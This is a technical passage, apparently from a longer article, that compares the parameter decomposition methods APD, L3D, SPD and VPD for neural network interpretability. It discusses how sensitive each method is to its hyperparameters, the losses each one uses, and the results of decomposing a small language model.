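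The models of superposition have too few places for components. With five features, a batch has 432 places but contains 512 active features on average. This did little harm, perhaps because some active features need no component. In the idealised pentagon, the bias is −0.35, so a feature with a value below 0.35 produces no output. That leaves about 333 features per batch that need a component.

With 40 features, a batch has 2,048 places for about 4,096 active features. APD mostly drops the features with small values. The values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the lower half contributes only an eighth of the total squared signal. The simplicity loss had a weight of 20 here, the highest in any of the experiments, so merging features to recover that eighth may not have been worthwhile. This explanation only works in hindsight, because nobody could have deduced $k = 1$ from an average of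 two active features.

### Which settings matter

Braun and colleagues found, from experience rather than a systematic comparison, that the learning rate schedule, number of training steps, batch size and $p$ usually had little influence. The loss weights had a significant influence, as did $k$ to a lesser extent. The researchers expected that more uniform settings would have given similar results.

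The earlier example with one weight shows how much a loss weight could matter. In the version where a second component holds whatever the first one lacks, the loss is

$$(1-s)^2 + \alpha s,$$

which is lowest at $s = 1 - \alpha/2$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the first component holds 0.9 of the weight, which is mild shrinkage. At $\alpha = 1$ it holds 0.5, and so does the second. APD then has no reason to prefer one to the other, and its selection can switch back and forth between them. A fivefold increase in one setting is enough to turn a small error into a failure to settle on any component. What counts as a large $\alpha$ also depends on the sizes of the weights and of the output errors, so a value that works on one network says little about the next.

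When they introduced SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues mainly blamed $k$, which they called "hyper-sensitive". The two accounts may fit different situations. On a toy model, the number of active features gives a rough starting value for $k$, so only the loss weights need a blind search. $k$ would need a blind search too on a network with unknown mechanisms, where the number of active features isn't known.

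Bushnaq and colleagues found that the four-layer language model needed 205 rank-one pieces for an average token of text, about 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the fourth. All four layers have the same architecture, so nobody could have predicted these numbers from the model's design. The numbers also depend on how strongly the researchers' method penalises active pieces. Setting $k$ for APD would therefore require an estimate that only a decomposition can provide.

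One could run APD at many values of $k$ and compare the results, but each value requires a full training run. The minimality loss also tends to fall as $k$ rises, so it can't identify the right value by itself. Judging the results by how convincing they look is risky too, because the APD decomposition looked convincing until a different method gave a conflicting result for $W_{\text{out}}$.

### Does the sensitivity fall with size?

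Braun and colleagues hoped that the problem would disappear in larger networks. They had fewer difficulties with their larger toy models, where features interfere less. The typical overlap between two random directions falls from about 0.71 in two dimensions to 0.32 in ten and 0.03 in 1,000.

Five months later, Bushnaq and two colleagues wrote that APD recovered the right mechanisms only for "a very narrow range" of settings, even on toy models. All three had worked on APD, so they knew how much tuning the original results had taken. However, they didn't measure the range, and they were recommending a new method.

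The two statements can both be true. The evidence for the hope comes from wider networks, which give features more room. Making networks deeper seems to have had the opposite effect, since the two-layer decomposition had more faults than the one-layer decomposition and APD worked poorly on anything deeper. Language models are both wide and deep, and they probably represent so many features that interference remains a problem despite their width. The toy results therefore give little reason to expect APD to be easier to tune on a language model.

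### What the successors replaced

Three later methods each kept some parts of APD and replaced the rest. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey published the first, L3D, in April 2025 in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. SPD followed in June. The third, an adversarial version that was applied to a language model in 2026, is called VPD because the initials APD were already in use.

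| | APD | L3D | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the pieces rebuild | weights | gradients | weights | weights |
| Size of a piece | up to full rank, in every matrix | low rank | rank one, in one matrix | rank one, in one matrix |
| How it chooses active pieces | gradient attributions | gradients | a learned function | a learned function |
| What keeps the number low | a fixed $k$ | a fixed $k$ | a penalty | a penalty |
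| Removals tried in training | all unselected components, completely | none | random, partial | random and adversarial, partial |

### Rebuilding gradients

L3D decomposes gradients instead of weights. It compares the network's output on one input with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and calculates the gradient of the difference with respect to every weight. Each gradient is a direction in parameter space. L3D then learns a set of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild any one gradient. In effect, it is a sparse autoencoder for gradients. Because the difference is a single number, each input needs only one backward pass, however many outputs the network has.

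The earlier network with two weights, which computes $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, shows what this can find. Let $y$ be its output and $y_r$ the reference output. The gradient of the squared difference is

$$2(y - y_r)\,(x_1, x_2).$$

If every input has only one nonzero entry, every gradient lies along $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and L3D needs only those two directions. The directions would be the same if the weights were $(5, 3)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, because L3D finds which weights affect the output for a given input, not what those weights contribute. Its directions therefore have no natural sign or size and don't add up to the network's weights. One can change the network's weights along a direction to see the effect, but can't run the direction as a network of its own.

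In the five-feature model of superposition, Chrisman and colleagues found five rank-one directions almost exactly parallel to the vectors representing the features. The error in reconstructing the gradients was 19%, which they attributed to interference when several features are active at once. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs where the corresponding feature was active, and moving them far enough turned that feature off.

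APD was very brittle on this same model. L3D also uses gradients and batch top-k, so those two features alone don't make the model impossible to decompose. But L3D has only one loss, so it has no loss weights to balance. This fits the APD team's experience that the loss weights were the most sensitive settings, though the evidence is weak because Chrisman and colleagues didn't test how sensitive L3D is to its own settings.

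They also defended local approximations, arguing that in current models, first-order estimates often predict well the effect of replacing some of a network's activations on one input with those from another. In the SPD paper, two of the three soon criticised gradient attributions. The two positions are compatible, since swapping activations between two ordinary inputs may be a much smaller change than deleting a component outright.

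### Learning what can be removed

SPD starts from rank-one pieces, with a separate set for each weight matrix. For the one-layer network, Bushnaq and colleagues used 100 pieces per matrix, which take 210,000 numbers to store. The functions that decide which pieces are active add another 9,800, and the total is 62 times smaller than APD's 13.65 million. For the two-layer network, they allowed 400 pieces per matrix, so SPD needs about 1.7 million numbers, only 12 times fewer than full-rank APD's roughly 20.5 million.

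Nearly all of this saving comes from the limit on rank. APD with 130 rank-one components would need 273,000 numbers, almost as few as SPD. Braun and colleagues had already tried such a limit on the two-layer network, where it also improved the results. APD therefore used so much memory because it left the rank open during training, not because its losses required it. SPD avoids this by deciding later which pieces belong together.

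The larger change is in how SPD decides what an input uses. Each piece $uv^\top$ has its own tiny neural network. This takes the dot product of $v$ with the activations entering the matrix and returns a number $g$ between 0 and 1, the piece's causal importance. A value of 1 means that the piece must stay, and 0 means that anyone may remove it, wholly or partly. SPD then multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

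where $r$ is a new random number between 0 and 1. With $g = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the piece runs at 0.6 of its full strength. SPD runs the network with every piece scaled in this way and trains the result to match the target's output. Another loss penalises every $g$ above zero.

A single piece shows how the two losses interact. Suppose it adds $a$ to the network's only output, and the penalty is $\beta g$. Averaged over $r$, the squared error is $a^2(1-g)^2/3$, so the total loss is

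$$\tfrac13 a^2(1-g)^2 + \beta g .$$

This is lowest at $g = 1 - 3\beta/(2a^2)$, or at zero if that expression is negative. With $\beta = 0.003$, a piece that adds 1 gets an importance of 0.996, and a piece that adds less than 0.067 gets zero. Raising $\beta$ tenfold lowers the first piece's importance only to 0.955 and raises the threshold only to 0.21. Unlike APD's $k$, which sets how many pieces count regardless of their effects, $\beta$ sets the smallest effect that counts.

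Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if there were no noise from batches or rounding, and unused mechanisms had no influence on the output, any $\beta$ above zero would be enough to make the right decomposition the best one. There is no such guarantee for $k$.

This design also removes the need to compute attributions. For the one-layer network, SPD makes one pass with all the pieces scaled and one for each matrix on its own. In total, each step takes compute equivalent to about ten forward passes, compared with 204 for APD. With 24 matrices, as in the four-layer language model, the same procedure would take about 76, regardless of vocabulary size. A piece with $g = 0$ still usually runs at some random strength, so it keeps receiving a gradient that can correct it if SPD has wrongly marked it as unnecessary. APD's minimality loss provides no such correction for unselected components.

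SPD still needs tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues call $\beta$ "much more forgiving" than $k$, but their values range from 0.003 for the small model of superposition to 0.000005 for the three-layer network, a factor of 600. The values aren't directly comparable, because the models have different numbers of outputs and the penalty took slightly different forms, but $\beta$ clearly doesn't transfer unchanged from one network to another. The number of pieces provided could also have helped SPD on the one-layer network, where it found the expected 100 pieces for $W_{\text{in}}$ with exactly 100 available. The two-layer result is better evidence that SPD can find the number itself, since it had 400 per matrix and again used 100.

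SPD adds a way to check the settings without knowing the correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that the decomposed network performs almost as well as the original, and that most inputs have some pieces with an importance of 1. To test the method on a known mechanism, they suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model, where it would change nothing, and seeing whether the method recovers it as a single component. In principle, this last test could work on APD too.

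### A small language model

VPD is the only one of these methods that has decomposed every layer of a language model, apart from the embedding and unembedding matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues provided 38,912 rank-one pieces for 24 matrices, and 9,972 stayed in use. (The earlier figure of 6,500 to 7,000 comes from a separate set of runs with a different threshold.) Storing all 38,912 pieces takes 60 to 150 million numbers, depending on how they were divided among the matrices. That is two to five times as many numbers as the weights themselves, whereas a thousand full-size APD components would take a thousand times as many as the weights.

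Two of VPD's changes expose weaknesses in how APD defined its criteria, and one concerns faithfulness. APD's faithfulness loss competes with its other losses. For each matrix, VPD instead puts any difference between the target's weights and the sum of the pieces into a remainder, so the pieces and remainder together sum exactly to the target's weights. This remainder resembles the one in the sham decomposition described earlier, but VPD always treats it as removable and scales it up and down during training, so the output would be wrong if the other pieces relied on it to cancel their errors. VPD still has a small penalty to keep the remainder from growing.

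The other change concerns rank as a measure of simplicity. Two mechanisms that read different directions but write to the same one have a sum of rank one:

$$uv_1^\top + uv_2^\top = u(v_1 + v_2)^\top .$$

APD's ideal description length would never be shorter with the two pieces kept separate. Merging them takes the same number of bits when only one is needed and fewer when both are. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some of their decompositions, where one piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activations pointed along $v$ or against it. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is necessary. Two pieces that are each necessary 100 times have a combined penalty of about 1,330, while one piece that is necessary 200 times has a penalty of about 1,530. APD's practical loss also discourages merging somewhat, because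 the merged piece is larger than either half, but only as a side effect of measuring size instead of rank.

The results on the language model are useful but far from exact. Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better:

| Pieces running | Cross-entropy | Share of the target's training compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
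| All pieces, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the closest equivalent to APD's sparse forward pass. With an average of 205 pieces per token, the network predicts text about as well as the target did after 12% of its training. It does better when the pieces judged unnecessary are partly present, so together they must still contribute something. The search for damaging removals described earlier also suggests this.

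Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders. When they trained each method on its standard objective, VPD gave more accurate predictions for a given number of active parts. When they trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it depended less on being tested the way it was trained.

The language model also has attention layers, which none of the networks in the APD paper had. A saturated softmax is likely to make gradient attributions misleading in heads that put most of their attention on one token. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that direct attention to recent tokens. Both have substantial weights in several heads, and removing one of them greatly reduced the model's attention to recent tokens. VPD's learned importance function rated each piece as necessary on more than 96% of tokens.

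These changes haven't removed the need to tune settings. VPD has five loss terms to balance, while APD had three. Bushnaq and colleagues include a training recipe to help others choose the weights, and they say they aren't confident that any of their losses is the best choice. But a researcher can adjust all five weights by watching how many pieces the method uses and how well they reproduce the model, without first guessing how many mechanisms an input needs.
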